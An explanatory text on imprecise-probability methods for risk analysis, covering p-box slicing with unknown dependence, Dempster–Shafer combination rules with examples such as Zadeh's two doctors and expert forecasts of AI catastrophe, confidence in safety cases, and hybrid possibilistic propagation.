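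We can see why by looking at the force, which causes failure when it pushes strongly in either direction. In the parametric p-box, the force is normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation and an unknown mean, so raising the chance of a strong push to the right lowers the chance of a strong push to the left. The free p-box also includes more spread-out distributions, which make strong pushes in both directions more likely.

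### From slices to an output

The standard way to calculate with free p-boxes is to turn them into many intervals. Schöbi and Sudret (2016), in *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, call this the slicing algorithm. With independent factors, it works like this:

1. Cut the probability scale of each factor, from 0 to 1, into slices. The height of a slice is its probability.
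2. Find the interval of values that belongs to each slice. Its left end is where the upper curve rises above the bottom of the slice, and its right end is where the lower curve reaches the top.
3. Take one slice from each factor and calculate the lowest and highest results that their intervals allow. Do this for every combination of slices.
4. Weight each combination by the product of its slices' probabilities, then add up the weights.

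The chance of exceeding a threshold is at most the total weight of the output intervals that extend above it and at least the total weight of those that lie entirely above it.

In the cyberattack example, two slices per factor are enough. If the lows and highs are hard limits and the middle values are medians, each factor has one slice from its low to its median and another from its median to its high, each with a probability of 0.5. This gives eight combinations, each with a weight of 0.125 if the factors are independent.

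| Factors in their upper slice | Combinations | Yearly loss | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $8,000 to $1m | 0.125 |
| One | 3 | $40,000 to $5m | 0.375 |
| Two | 3 | $0.2m to $25m | 0.375 |
| All three | 1 | $1m to $125m | 0.125 |

Four of the eight intervals extend above $5m, but none lies entirely above it, so the chance of a loss above $5m is between 0 and 0.5. Only one interval extends above $25m, so the chance of a loss above $25m is between 0 and 0.125. The mean loss is between about $0.2m and $27m.

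Interval arithmetic alone would have given the range from $8,000 to $125m, with no limit on how likely the worst losses are. The lognormal simulation gave a 2.9% chance of a loss above $25m, but it relied on a distribution shape that the nine numbers don't establish.

The simulation also treated the lows and highs as 5th and 95th percentiles. A p-box can do this too, using four slices per factor with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The top slices for attempts and damage then have no upper limit, and the top slice for the chance of success ends at 100%. If the factors are independent, the chance of a loss above $25m is between about 0.01% and 23%.

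Extra slices would not change any of these results, because the curves are flat between the known values. But smooth curves need many slices, and Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues use 100 as their standard. With fewer slices the output is too wide, never too narrow, because each interval contains every value that any permitted distribution could take within that slice.

Repeated variables are more dangerous with p-boxes than in interval arithmetic, where they can only make the result too wide. Suppose x is equally likely to lie between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1. Its square then has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.5. Software that multiplies the p-box for x by itself, as if the two copies were independent, puts that chance at exactly 25%. Ferson and colleagues warn that the bounds are no longer guaranteed in this situation. Slicing x once and squaring each interval avoids the problem.

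### When the dependence is unknown

Without the independence assumption, the eight loss intervals stay the same, but their weights no longer have to be 0.125. Any weights are possible as long as they aren't negative and each slice keeps its total probability of 0.5. The analyst looks for the weights that make a given loss as likely as possible.

For a loss above $5m, at least two factors must be in their upper slices. The probabilities of the three upper slices add up to 1.5, and each combination that could exceed $5m uses at least two of them, so the total weight of those combinations can't be more than 1.5/2, or 0.75. For a loss above $25m, all three factors must be in their upper slices, so the limit is the Fréchet upper bound, 0.5. These weights attain the two limits:

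| | No factor in upper slice | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Highest chance above $5m | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Highest chance above $25m | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, each of the three combinations with two upper slices has a weight of 0.25. Each factor is in its upper slice in two of these combinations, so its upper slice gets the required total weight of 0.5.

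Under perfect dependence (the bottom row), the chance of a loss above $5m is at most 0.5, no higher than under independence. An analyst who tried only these two cases would therefore miss the 0.75. If the lows and highs are read as percentiles, dropping the independence assumption raises the highest possible chance of a loss above $25m from 23% to 60%.

No single pattern of dependence produces both 0.75 and 0.5. Each curve of an output p-box shows the limit at each threshold separately, so the curve as a whole may not be a possible distribution. This matters if someone uses the curve to calculate something else, such as its mean. The mean along the high-loss edge is about $70m, but the highest mean that any dependence allows is $63m.

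If only a factor's limits are known, its dependence on other factors doesn't matter. Ferson and colleagues point out that this is usually true when a calculation combines two inputs and one is only an interval. If the organisation didn't know the median damage, damage could be $5m every time, so it wouldn't depend on the other factors. The highest possible chance of a loss above $25m would then be 0.25 if attempts and the chance of success were independent of each other, whatever their relation to damage.

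### The herd-inspection model

The best weights for the cyberattack example are easy to find by hand. Larger models need linear programming, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under constraints that are also sums. In the June 2026 paper, Iskandar uses linear programming in a model of imported livestock.

Inspectors test some animals from a herd before letting it into the country. Each test costs money. If a test finds a diseased animal, the importer loses the herd, and if diseased animals get through, they may cause an outbreak. The model calculates the expected loss when inspectors test ten animals. It has four uncertain inputs:

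- The probability that an animal is infected is between 0.0002 and 0.0032, with a median of 0.0016.
- An outbreak costs between 5 million and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million.
- The test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects a diseased animal, has a beta distribution with a mean of 85%.
- The test's specificity, the chance that it clears a healthy animal, has a beta distribution with a mean of 90%.

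The first two inputs are p-boxes. Iskandar assumed the median infection probability, because the limits alone would have said too little about likelihood.

In the scenario with the widest results, infection probability and outbreak cost are independent. Sensitivity and specificity have a Gaussian copula with a correlation of −0.85, so a test that misses fewer diseased animals tends to raise more false alarms. The relationship between the two pairs is unknown. With 20 slices per input, each pair has 400 combinations, and the whole model has 160,000. For each of these, the computer calculates the loss at all 16 corners and keeps the lowest and highest values. Checking only the corners is safe if the loss is monotone in each input.

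The unknowns are the 160,000 weights. Let w(u, v) be the weight on combination u of the first pair together with combination v of the second. To find the highest possible chance of a loss above 3 million, the computer solves this problem:

maximise the sum of w(u, v) over all cases whose highest loss is above 3 million

subject to:

- w(u, v) ≥ 0 for every u and v
- for each u, the sum of w(u, v) over all v equals the known weight of u
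- for each v, the sum of w(u, v) over all u equals the known weight of v

Each u has a weight of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and the weights of v come from the copula. A second linear programme gives the lowest possible chance by minimising the weight of the cases whose lowest loss is above 3 million. Solving both programmes at many thresholds gives the curves of the output p-box.

The table shows all eleven scenarios. In each, the lower limit is 0.308 million for the median loss and zero for the chance of a loss above 3 million.

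| Scenario | Infection probability and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the pairs | Highest median loss (millions) | Highest chance above 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | Independent | Independent | 2.912 | 0.477 |
| 2 | Gaussian copula | Independent | Independent | 2.856 | 0.464 |
| 3 | Unknown | Independent | Independent | 3.024 | 0.502 |
| 4 | Independent | Gaussian copula | Independent | 2.912 | 0.475 |
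| 5 | Independent | Unknown | Independent | 2.940 | 0.475 |
| 6 | Gaussian copula | Gaussian copula | Independent | 2.884 | 0.463 |
| 7 | Gaussian copula | Unknown | Independent | 2.884 | 0.462 |
| 8 | Unknown | Gaussian copula | Independent | 3.024 | 0.500 |
| 9 | Unknown | Unknown | Independent | 2.968 | 0.500 |
| 10 | Independent | Gaussian copula | Unknown | 3.080 | 0.525 |
| 11 | Gaussian copula | Gaussian copula | Gaussian copula | 2.912 | 0.477 |

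Iskandar also ran a conventional Monte Carlo simulation with a precise distribution for every input. Assuming independent inputs, the simulation gave a median loss of 1.43 million, while the p-box gave a median between 0.31 million and 2.91 million.

Most of that width comes from not knowing the distributions of infection probability and outbreak cost. The range for the median is only about 6% wider in the widest scenario than under full independence. The highest possible chance of a loss above 3 million rises from 0.477 to 0.525, and some of this rise may come from replacing the precise distributions of sensitivity and specificity with slices. Better data on infections and outbreak costs could therefore narrow the result much more than a study of correlations. In the cyberattack example, by contrast, unknown dependence quadruples the highest possible chance of a loss above $25m, because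 a loss that large requires all three factors to be high at once.

Small differences between the scenarios mean little. Scenario 9 assumes less than scenario 8, so its exact bounds can't be narrower, yet its highest median is lower. Scenario 5 likewise has a slightly lower chance of a large loss than scenario 1 despite assuming less. These discrepancies must come from approximations in the calculation.

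The minimum and maximum of each input need particular care. In the 2021 paper, Iskandar reanalysed a study that compared the value of the health benefits of computer-assisted knee replacement with its extra cost. The operation was always worth its cost with precise distributions, but might not be with p-boxes that used the same published limits. When the limits were ten times as wide, the output p-box extended to a net loss of at least £600,000.

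### Cost and shortcuts

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Twenty factors with five slices each give 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, combinations. At a millisecond per combination, the calculation would take about 3,000 years. Each combination also needs its own search for the lowest and highest result. If the model has other inputs with precise distributions, the computer repeats all of this for every random draw of those inputs.

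Combining p-boxes takes much less computation when the factors are independent and the model is monotone, meaning that raising any factor can only raise the result. An analyst can then run two ordinary simulations, one along each edge of the p-boxes. In the cyberattack example, the simulation for the high edge chooses with equal probability between 100 and 500 attempts, between a 1% and a 5% chance of success, and between $1m and $5m of damage.

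For other models with independent factors, the computer can sample combinations at random instead of working through all of them. For each sample, it draws a percentile for each factor, looks up the interval at that percentile, and calculates the lowest and highest results across those intervals. Schöbi and Sudret consider this more efficient, but sampling error may make the output too narrow, so it no longer has the guarantee of full slicing.

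A fast approximation of the model also saves time. For the mass on springs, Schöbi and Sudret needed fewer than 200 runs of the original model to estimate the limits. Most of their estimates were within about 1% of those from a simulation with ten million draws, and the largest error was about 6%. In 2026, Iskandar recommended adding the approximation's error to the output p-box, because otherwise the bounds can look more certain than they are.

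### Why sampling inside a p-box can miss its edges

Two-loop sampling is an alternative, but it can give a range that is far too narrow. The outer loop draws many distributions from inside the p-boxes, the inner loop runs a simulation with each, and the analyst reports the lowest and highest results.

Schöbi and Sudret illustrate this with a truss (a framework of bars) that carries seven loads. Each load has a lognormal distribution with a mean between 95 and 105 kilonewtons and a standard deviation between 13 and 17 kilonewtons. The truss fails if its middle sags by 29 millimetres or more. In 2013, Hurtado sampled values of the means and standard deviations and reported a failure probability between 0.32% and 2.37%. Schöbi and Sudret searched for the extremes directly and found that the true range was much wider, from 0.025% to 7.6%.

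The failure probability is highest when all seven means and all seven standard deviations are at their maximum. If a simulation draws these fourteen numbers independently and uniformly from their intervals, the chance that every number lands in the top tenth of its interval is one in 100 trillion. More draws therefore help very little, and the results will look stable long before they come close to the highest failure probability.

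Free p-boxes are even harder to explore this way. In the cyberattack example with independent factors, the chance of a loss above $25m can be 0.125 only if the distributions of at least two factors have a gap just above the middle value. For example, each factor might be between its low and middle values half the time and between three and five times its middle value the other half. The loss is at least $27m whenever all three are high. Single-peaked distributions have no such gap, so an analyst who sampled only those would never reach 0.125. Slicing reaches this limit because it works directly with the edges of the p-box.

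## How does Dempster–Shafer theory represent ignorance and conflict?

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an analyst give weight to a set of possible answers without dividing that weight among them. Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed them into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Analysts use it to carry uncertain inputs through a model, much as they would with p-boxes. They also use it to combine what several sources report about the same question, and this use has caused most of the controversy.

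### Mass, belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026) introduces the theory with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. You have seen only three of the die's sides, one with a star and two blank, and want to know how sure you can be that the next roll will show a star.

The weight on a set of answers is called its mass, and the masses add up to 1. "Star" has a mass of 1/6 from the side with the star, and "no star" has a mass of 2/6 from the two blank sides. The other 3/6 goes to the set "star or no star", because each unseen side could be either. Mass on the set of all possible answers represents ignorance.

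The belief in a claim is the total mass that implies it, and its plausibility is the total mass that doesn't contradict it. If m(B) is the mass on a set B, then for any claim A:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A

For the star, belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6, or 4/6. Plausibility is also 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim, here 1 − 2/6. The beliefs in "star" and "no star" add up to 1/2, whereas probabilities would have to add up to 1.

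With more than two possible answers, mass can also go to a set that contains several of the answers but not all of them. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe an expert who puts the chance that component A caused a failure at 0.3 and knows nothing about the other two possible causes, B and C. The principle of indifference would give B and C 0.35 each. An analyst using Dempster–Shafer theory can instead put 0.7 on the set "B or C". The belief that B was the cause is then zero, the plausibility that B was the cause is 0.7, and the belief that the cause was either B or C is 0.7.

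### Passing masses through a model

The analyst passes masses on intervals through a risk model by combining them in the same way as the slices of a p-box. If the factors are independent, the analyst multiplies their masses.

Suppose an expert on cyberattacks is 90% sure of each range in the running example. She will commit the other 10% only to wider ranges of 0 to 5,000 attempts, a 0 to 100% chance of success, and $0 to $50m of damage. Each factor then has a mass of 0.9 on its original range and 0.1 on the wider one.

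| Factors using the wider range | Combinations | Yearly loss | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $8,000 to $125m | 0.729 |
| One | 3 | 0 to $1.25bn or $2.5bn | 0.243 |
| Two | 3 | 0 to $12.5bn or $25bn | 0.027 |
| All three | 1 | 0 to $250bn | 0.001 |

The belief that the loss is at most $125m is 0.729, so the plausibility of a larger loss is 0.271. The belief in a larger loss is zero, because every interval also includes losses of $125m or less. If the expert meant that each factor has a 5% chance of being above its range and a 5% chance of being below, the analyst could instead assign 0.05 to each side, giving each factor three intervals that don't overlap.

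Any set of masses on intervals gives a p-box. Its lower curve at x is the belief that the quantity is at most x, and its upper curve is the plausibility of the same claim. But the p-box may hold less information than the masses. Suppose half the mass for damage is on $0.2m to $2m and half is on $1m to $5m. Putting half on $0.2m to $5m and half on $1m to $2m instead gives the same p-box. However, the belief that damage is between $1m and $2m is zero with the first set of masses and 0.5 with the second.

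If the masses are correct, belief and plausibility in calculations like these are lower and upper bounds on a probability. Lohn warns that they may no longer be bounds after an analyst combines conflicting sources.

### Combining two experts

To combine two sources, the analyst pairs each set from one source with each set from the other, multiplies their masses, and assigns the product to the answers the two sets share. Lohn writes each expert's view of a possible AI catastrophe as three masses, [C, N, I], for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. His example uses two invented experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. The combined result depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent belief in no catastrophe or ignorance.

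If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Every pairing supports catastrophe except ignorance with ignorance, which has a mass of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Combined belief is therefore 0.32. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has evidence against catastrophe.

If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and some pairings contradict each other:

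- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- one for and one against: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule throws away the conflicting 0.29 and divides the rest by 0.71 so that the masses add up to 1 again. Belief and plausibility are then both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule, which Ronald Yager proposed in 1987, moves the 0.29 to ignorance instead, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32.

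| Meaning of the remainder | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Ignorance | Averaging | 0.175 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against | Averaging | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Lohn also tries an intermediate case, in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% of the mass to ignorance. The triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The two rules then nearly agree, both giving a belief of about 0.08 and a plausibility of just under 0.6.

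Dempster's rule combines two experts' probabilities of catastrophe, 15% and 20%, into 4.2%, which may seem odd because it is lower than either. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and then saw separate evidence, because each has moved towards "no catastrophe". If both had started at 1%, each would have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would put the combined probability at 81%. The triplets don't include the experts' starting probabilities.

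### When the experts share their evidence

Both rules multiply masses, which is right only if the experts' evidence is independent. Independence between factors is a separate matter, since attack attempts and damage may be unrelated even if an analyst took both estimates from the same report.

Suppose ten experts all hold the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85]. If each has a separate reason for concern, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85^10, or 0.80. If their concern all comes from the same article, belief should stay at 0.15. Repetition distorts belief as badly in the other direction, since combining ten copies of [0.15, 0.85, 0] lowers the belief in catastrophe from 0.15 to about 3 in 100 million.

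*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by allowing the pairings to have joint masses other than the products. For Lohn's two experts, with each expert's remaining mass assigned to ignorance, the combined belief could then be anywhere from 0.20, if their evidence overlaps as much as possible, to 0.35, if it never overlaps.

For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. The analyst raises each expert's masses to a power, with powers that add up to 1, then multiplies them entry by entry and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two equally weighted experts, both powers are 1/2. Pooling [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0] this way gives a belief of 0.174, close to the average of 0.175. If ten experts give identical masses, both logarithmic pooling and averaging return those same masses.

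Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling to averaging because it is externally Bayesian, which Lohn explains as meaning that the order of combination doesn't matter. The term usually means instead that if the experts all learn a new fact, updating before pooling gives the same answer as updating afterwards. Order does matter if the analyst pools two experts equally and then pools the result equally with a third, because the third expert gets half the weight.

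Zeros cause a worse problem. Suppose the first expert assigns all remaining mass to evidence against catastrophe, [0.15, 0.85, 0], and the second assigns it to ignorance, [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Catastrophe is the only entry to which both gave any mass, so logarithmic pooling gives it a belief of 1.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule also involves zeros. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, raised it in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, one doctor assigns a patient a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

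A tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, and its combined mass is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the belief in a tumour is 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

| Method | Belief in a tumour | Plausibility of a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | 1 |
| Yager | 0.0001 | 1 |
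| Union of the two diagnoses | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Averaging | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dempster, with each doctor 99% reliable | 0.015 | 0.02 |

One defence of the rule is that its result follows from the doctors' probabilities. The first doctor gave concussion no chance and the second gave meningitis none, so if both are right, only the tumour remains. Multiplying the probabilities, as in Bayes' theorem, leads to the same conclusion. *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for an R package, credits Rolf Haenni with showing in 2005 that the surprise came mostly from how Zadeh modelled the case.

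Doctors are rarely so certain, and allowing for a small chance of error changes the answer completely. If the analyst treats each doctor as 99% reliable and assigns the other 1% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.49 each to meningitis and concussion, and only 0.015 to a tumour. Sentz and Ferson trace this remedy, called discounting, to Shafer's book.

Another remedy is to assume that at least one doctor is right, but not necessarily both. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed giving the mass of each pairing to the union of its two sets. "Meningitis or concussion" then gets 0.98, and the plausibility of a tumour is only 0.02. This seems a better summary than Yager's. Under his rule the conflict goes to the set of all three diseases, so a tumour becomes fully plausible even though neither doctor suspected one. (In Lohn's example with evidence against, the union rule and Yager's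 rule agree, because "catastrophe or no catastrophe" already covers everything.)

Some critics want to replace Dempster's rule. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues that the theory's foundations are contradictory and recommends the PCR5 rule, which returns each conflicting mass to the claims that produced it, in proportion to their original masses. In the doctors example, PCR5 gives a tumour a mass of 0.0003. Sentz and Ferson survey many such rules and conclude that the choice depends on how large and how relevant the conflict is. An analyst therefore has to decide why the sources disagree before choosing a rule, and different explanations can lead to very different numbers.

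### What does a degree of belief mean?

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), Pearl praised the theory as a rich language for describing evidence but found it unreliable for reasoning from it. Among other problems, its usual treatment of if–then rules gave counterintuitive conclusions when he chained rules or reasoned by cases.

A puzzle illustrates the trouble with cases. A judge will pardon one of three prisoners, Anna, Ben and Carl, chosen at random. Anna asks a guard to name one of the other two who will not be pardoned. If Anna is the one to be pardoned, the guard could name either Ben or Carl, and nobody knows which.

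Before the guard answers, the belief that Anna will be pardoned is 1/3. If he names Ben, Dempster's rule removes Ben's third and rescales the rest, so the belief in Anna's pardon rises to 1/2. It also rises to 1/2 if he names Carl. Anna therefore knows in advance that her belief will be 1/2 whatever the guard says, yet it is only 1/3 now. This can't happen in probability theory, where her chances after the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is, average 1/3 however the guard chooses whom to name.

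In a message to other researchers, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, Pearl (1999) said that the theory made sense to him once he read belief as the probability that a claim is provable. On this reading, the evidence about the die has a 1/6 chance of guaranteeing a star. That is useful, but someone betting on the roll needs the probability of a star.

Shafer's defence starts from a witness who may or may not be reliable. In Lohn's version, Mrs. Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, which gives his guilt a mass of 0.8. The other 0.2 isn't evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, then accuses Professor Plum. There is only one killer, so the witnesses can't both be reliable, which removes a mass of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. That leaves 0.2 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.05 for the case where neither witness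 is reliable. Rescaling these masses to sum to 1 gives a belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's.

Each step uses ordinary probabilities about the witnesses, and Dempster's rule only excludes an impossible combination. This is a good defence when the sources are independent and somebody can estimate how reliable each one is. It is harder to apply to forecasts of AI catastrophe, because nobody has a record of how often an expert's arguments on that subject turn out to be sound.

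The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. According to *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992), Pearl considered probability theory sufficient unless another method had a clear advantage, while his opponents thought researchers should develop several methods in parallel and find out where each works best. Philosophers still defend the theory, including Smith (2022), who argues that belief functions are better than sets of probabilities at making degrees of belief respect the evidence.

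### From masses back to a probability

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability with the formula

p = C / (C + N)

For the die this gives 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. This estimate is sensible if the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. But because the formula leaves out ignorance, it can give strange results when there is little evidence.

Another method divides the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. A third makes the probabilities proportional to the plausibilities. Cobb and Shenoy compare these last two methods, find that they can produce qualitatively different models, and argue for using plausibilities.

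| Triplet [C, N, I] | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split evenly | Proportional to plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], the die | 33% | 42% | 44% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 100% | 62.5% | 57% |

Lohn uses the middle two triplets to show that the same probability, 25%, can result from very different states of knowledge. The third row represents almost total ignorance, but its 25% comes entirely from the ratio of two tiny masses, and moving 0.001 from N to C would double it to 50%. Lohn describes ignorance as equivalent to starting from a probability of 0.5, which is much closer to 49.9% than to 25%. In the last row, modest evidence for catastrophe and none against it produces a probability of 100%.

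The conversion also affects Lohn's explanation of why experts disagree. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptical group put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn points out that the two groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. However, if the analyst splits ignorance evenly, these triplets give probabilities of 25% and 50%, which differ by a factor of two instead of 250 and no longer match the groups' estimates.

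None of this undermines Lohn's practical advice to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers could show whether two experts disagree about the case for catastrophe, the case against it, or how much anyone knows. A policymaker can use the answers without choosing a combination rule or converting anything to a probability.

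Lohn concedes that the available rules can produce varied and sometimes paradoxical results, and that no rule is always best. Experts would still have to put numbers on something nobody can measure. Their beliefs and plausibilities might be less accurate than their probabilities, because they have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn sees the theory's main benefit as clearer thinking and communication. He recommends it only for subjects where ignorance dominates, and considers ordinary probability often appropriate for cyberattacks, which are common enough to provide statistics.

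### Tests on safety arguments

Engineers have tried to use the theory to measure how far they should trust a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a closely related method, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. They took the inventors' own examples, changed them slightly and checked whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine techniques and had no suitable example for testing the other three.

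One Dempster–Shafer technique gave a score of 0.801 to the claim that engineers had dealt with all 21 hazards in a system. Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with mostly negative evidence. The score fell only to 0.765, because the other hazards outweighed that one. They then relabelled nineteen of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079.

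The Bayesian techniques had similar problems. In one, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Graydon and Holloway objected that nobody had shown that the techniques gave trustworthy answers, though they did not conclude that the underlying theories were wrong. One team had compared its Dempster–Shafer technique with the judgments of 31 students, but had used the same judgments to set the technique's parameters. Graydon and Holloway suggested checking whether scores are similar across analysts and across equally good arguments for the same system, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

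Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that their method avoids these counterexamples because reviewers calculate confidence only after they have resolved every objection and accepted each step of the argument as true. The bad evidence about one hazard would halt the review before anyone produced a score. This protection comes from the review rather than the calculation, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge is also fairly insensitive to one weak claim among many.

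Bloomfield and Rushby consider the relabelling example contrived. They argue that if engineers split a test campaign into ten parts, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole, so the overall score wouldn't change much. That depends on assessors lowering their numbers when somebody redraws the categories. Bloomfield and Rushby don't defend the Dempster–Shafer techniques either. They consider the theory plausible for judging individual pieces of evidence but a poor fit for the logical steps that connect them, and they use ordinary probability instead.

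## How can probabilistic and possibilistic inputs be used in one model?

An organisation may have logged thousands of attack attempts but have only one expert's opinion of what a successful attack would cost. Hybrid propagation samples the well-documented factor from a probability distribution, as in a Monte Carlo simulation, and carries the poorly known one through the model as a possibility distribution. The result is a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a large loss.

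### Grading values by how possible they are

A possibility distribution, π, grades every value from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). At least one value must have a grade of 1, but the grades needn't sum to 1. *Prise en compte de l'incertitude dans l'évaluation du risque d'exposition aux polluants* (Guyonnet, Dubois and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a soil whose porosity is probably between 0.25 and 0.4 but could be as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.5. The grade is 1 from 0.25 to 0.4 and falls to 0 at 0.15 and 0.5.

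In the cyberattack example, suppose the expert is sure that damage per success is between $0.2m and $5m, and considers $1m the most likely value. A triangular possibility distribution for this estimate rises from 0 at $0.2m to 1 at $1m, then falls to 0 at $5m. Damage of $3m therefore has a grade of 0.5.

The possibility of a claim is the highest grade among the values that would make it true, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite claim:

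Π(A) = highest π(x) for any x in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

The claim that damage is above $3m has a possibility of 0.5. Its necessity is zero because the opposite claim, that damage is $3m or less, includes the fully possible value of $1m. *Divide-and-conquer with finite sample sizes* (2025) describes possibility theory as "probability theory with integration replaced by optimization".

An alpha-cut is the set of values graded at least α. For damage, it runs from 0.2 + 0.8α to 5 − 4α million dollars, so the 0.5-cut is $0.6m to $3m and the 0.1-cut is $0.28m to $4.6m. Because each cut lies inside every cut with a lower α, possibility theory is a special case of Dempster–Shafer theory in which all the intervals with mass are nested. Necessity is then the belief, and possibility is the plausibility.

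### A possibility distribution as a set of probability distributions

A possibility distribution also describes the set of all probability distributions that give each alpha-cut a probability of at least 1 − α. For damage, every distribution in the set gives a probability of at least 50% to the range $0.6m to $3m and at most 25% to damage above $4m.

Dubois and Guyonnet (2011) explain in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty* that a possibility triangle covers every probability distribution with the same mode and limits. This holds if the probability density never rises as you move from the mode to either limit, because shrinking the range towards the mode by a tenth then removes at most a tenth of the probability. The triangle for damage covers the uniform and triangular probability distributions. It doesn't quite cover the log-uniform, whose density is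 highest at $0.2m. The log-uniform gives damage below $0.25m a probability of 6.9%, and the triangle allows at most 6.25%.

The triangle would be wrong if the expert's $1m were a median. The earlier p-box for damage would represent that statement better.

Possibility distributions suit experts who give several nested ranges with a confidence for each. The expert in the Dempster–Shafer example was 90% sure of her original damage range of $0.2m to $5m, so values in that range get a grade of 1 and other values up to $50m get 0.1. Dubois and Guyonnet would reserve precise probability distributions for known variability, such as the variation in children's body weights in a large survey.

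Converting the damage triangle to a p-box loses information, as it does with other masses on intervals. The p-box no longer guarantees any probability that damage falls between $0.6m and $3m.

### The hybrid algorithm

1. Draw a value for each probabilistic factor, as in an ordinary Monte Carlo simulation.
2. Choose a value of α and take that alpha-cut of every possibilistic factor.
3. Find the lowest and highest outputs that the draw and the cuts allow, using interval arithmetic or a search.
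4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other values of α. The nested output intervals form a possibility distribution for this draw.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for many draws.
6. For any claim about the output, average its necessity over the draws to get the belief, and average its possibility to get the plausibility.

Suppose a simulation of attack attempts and their chances of success produces three equally weighted draws of 0.1, 1 and 10 successful attacks a year. With the triangular possibility distribution for damage, the chance of a yearly loss above $3m is as follows.

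| Successful attacks a year | Full range of loss | Necessity of a loss above $3m | Possibility of a loss above $3m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.02m to $0.5m | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $0.2m to $5m | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | $2m to $50m | 0.875 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.29 | 0.5 |

With ten attacks, the loss is $3m or less only if each attack causes at most $0.3m. The possibility of this is 0.125, so the necessity of a loss above $3m is 0.875.

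The 0.5 is an upper limit on the overall probability, but more than half of the draws could exceed $3m. If every successful attack costs $5m, two of the three do. The algorithm gives that case little weight because $5m is at the edge of the triangle. At α = 0 the share of draws above $3m can be from zero to two-thirds, and for any α above 0.5 it is exactly one-third. Baudrit and Dubois (2005), in *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation*, show that belief and plausibility are the averages of these lower and upper limits over all values of α. An analyst who reports only the averages leaves out the possibility that two-thirds of the draws exceed $3m.

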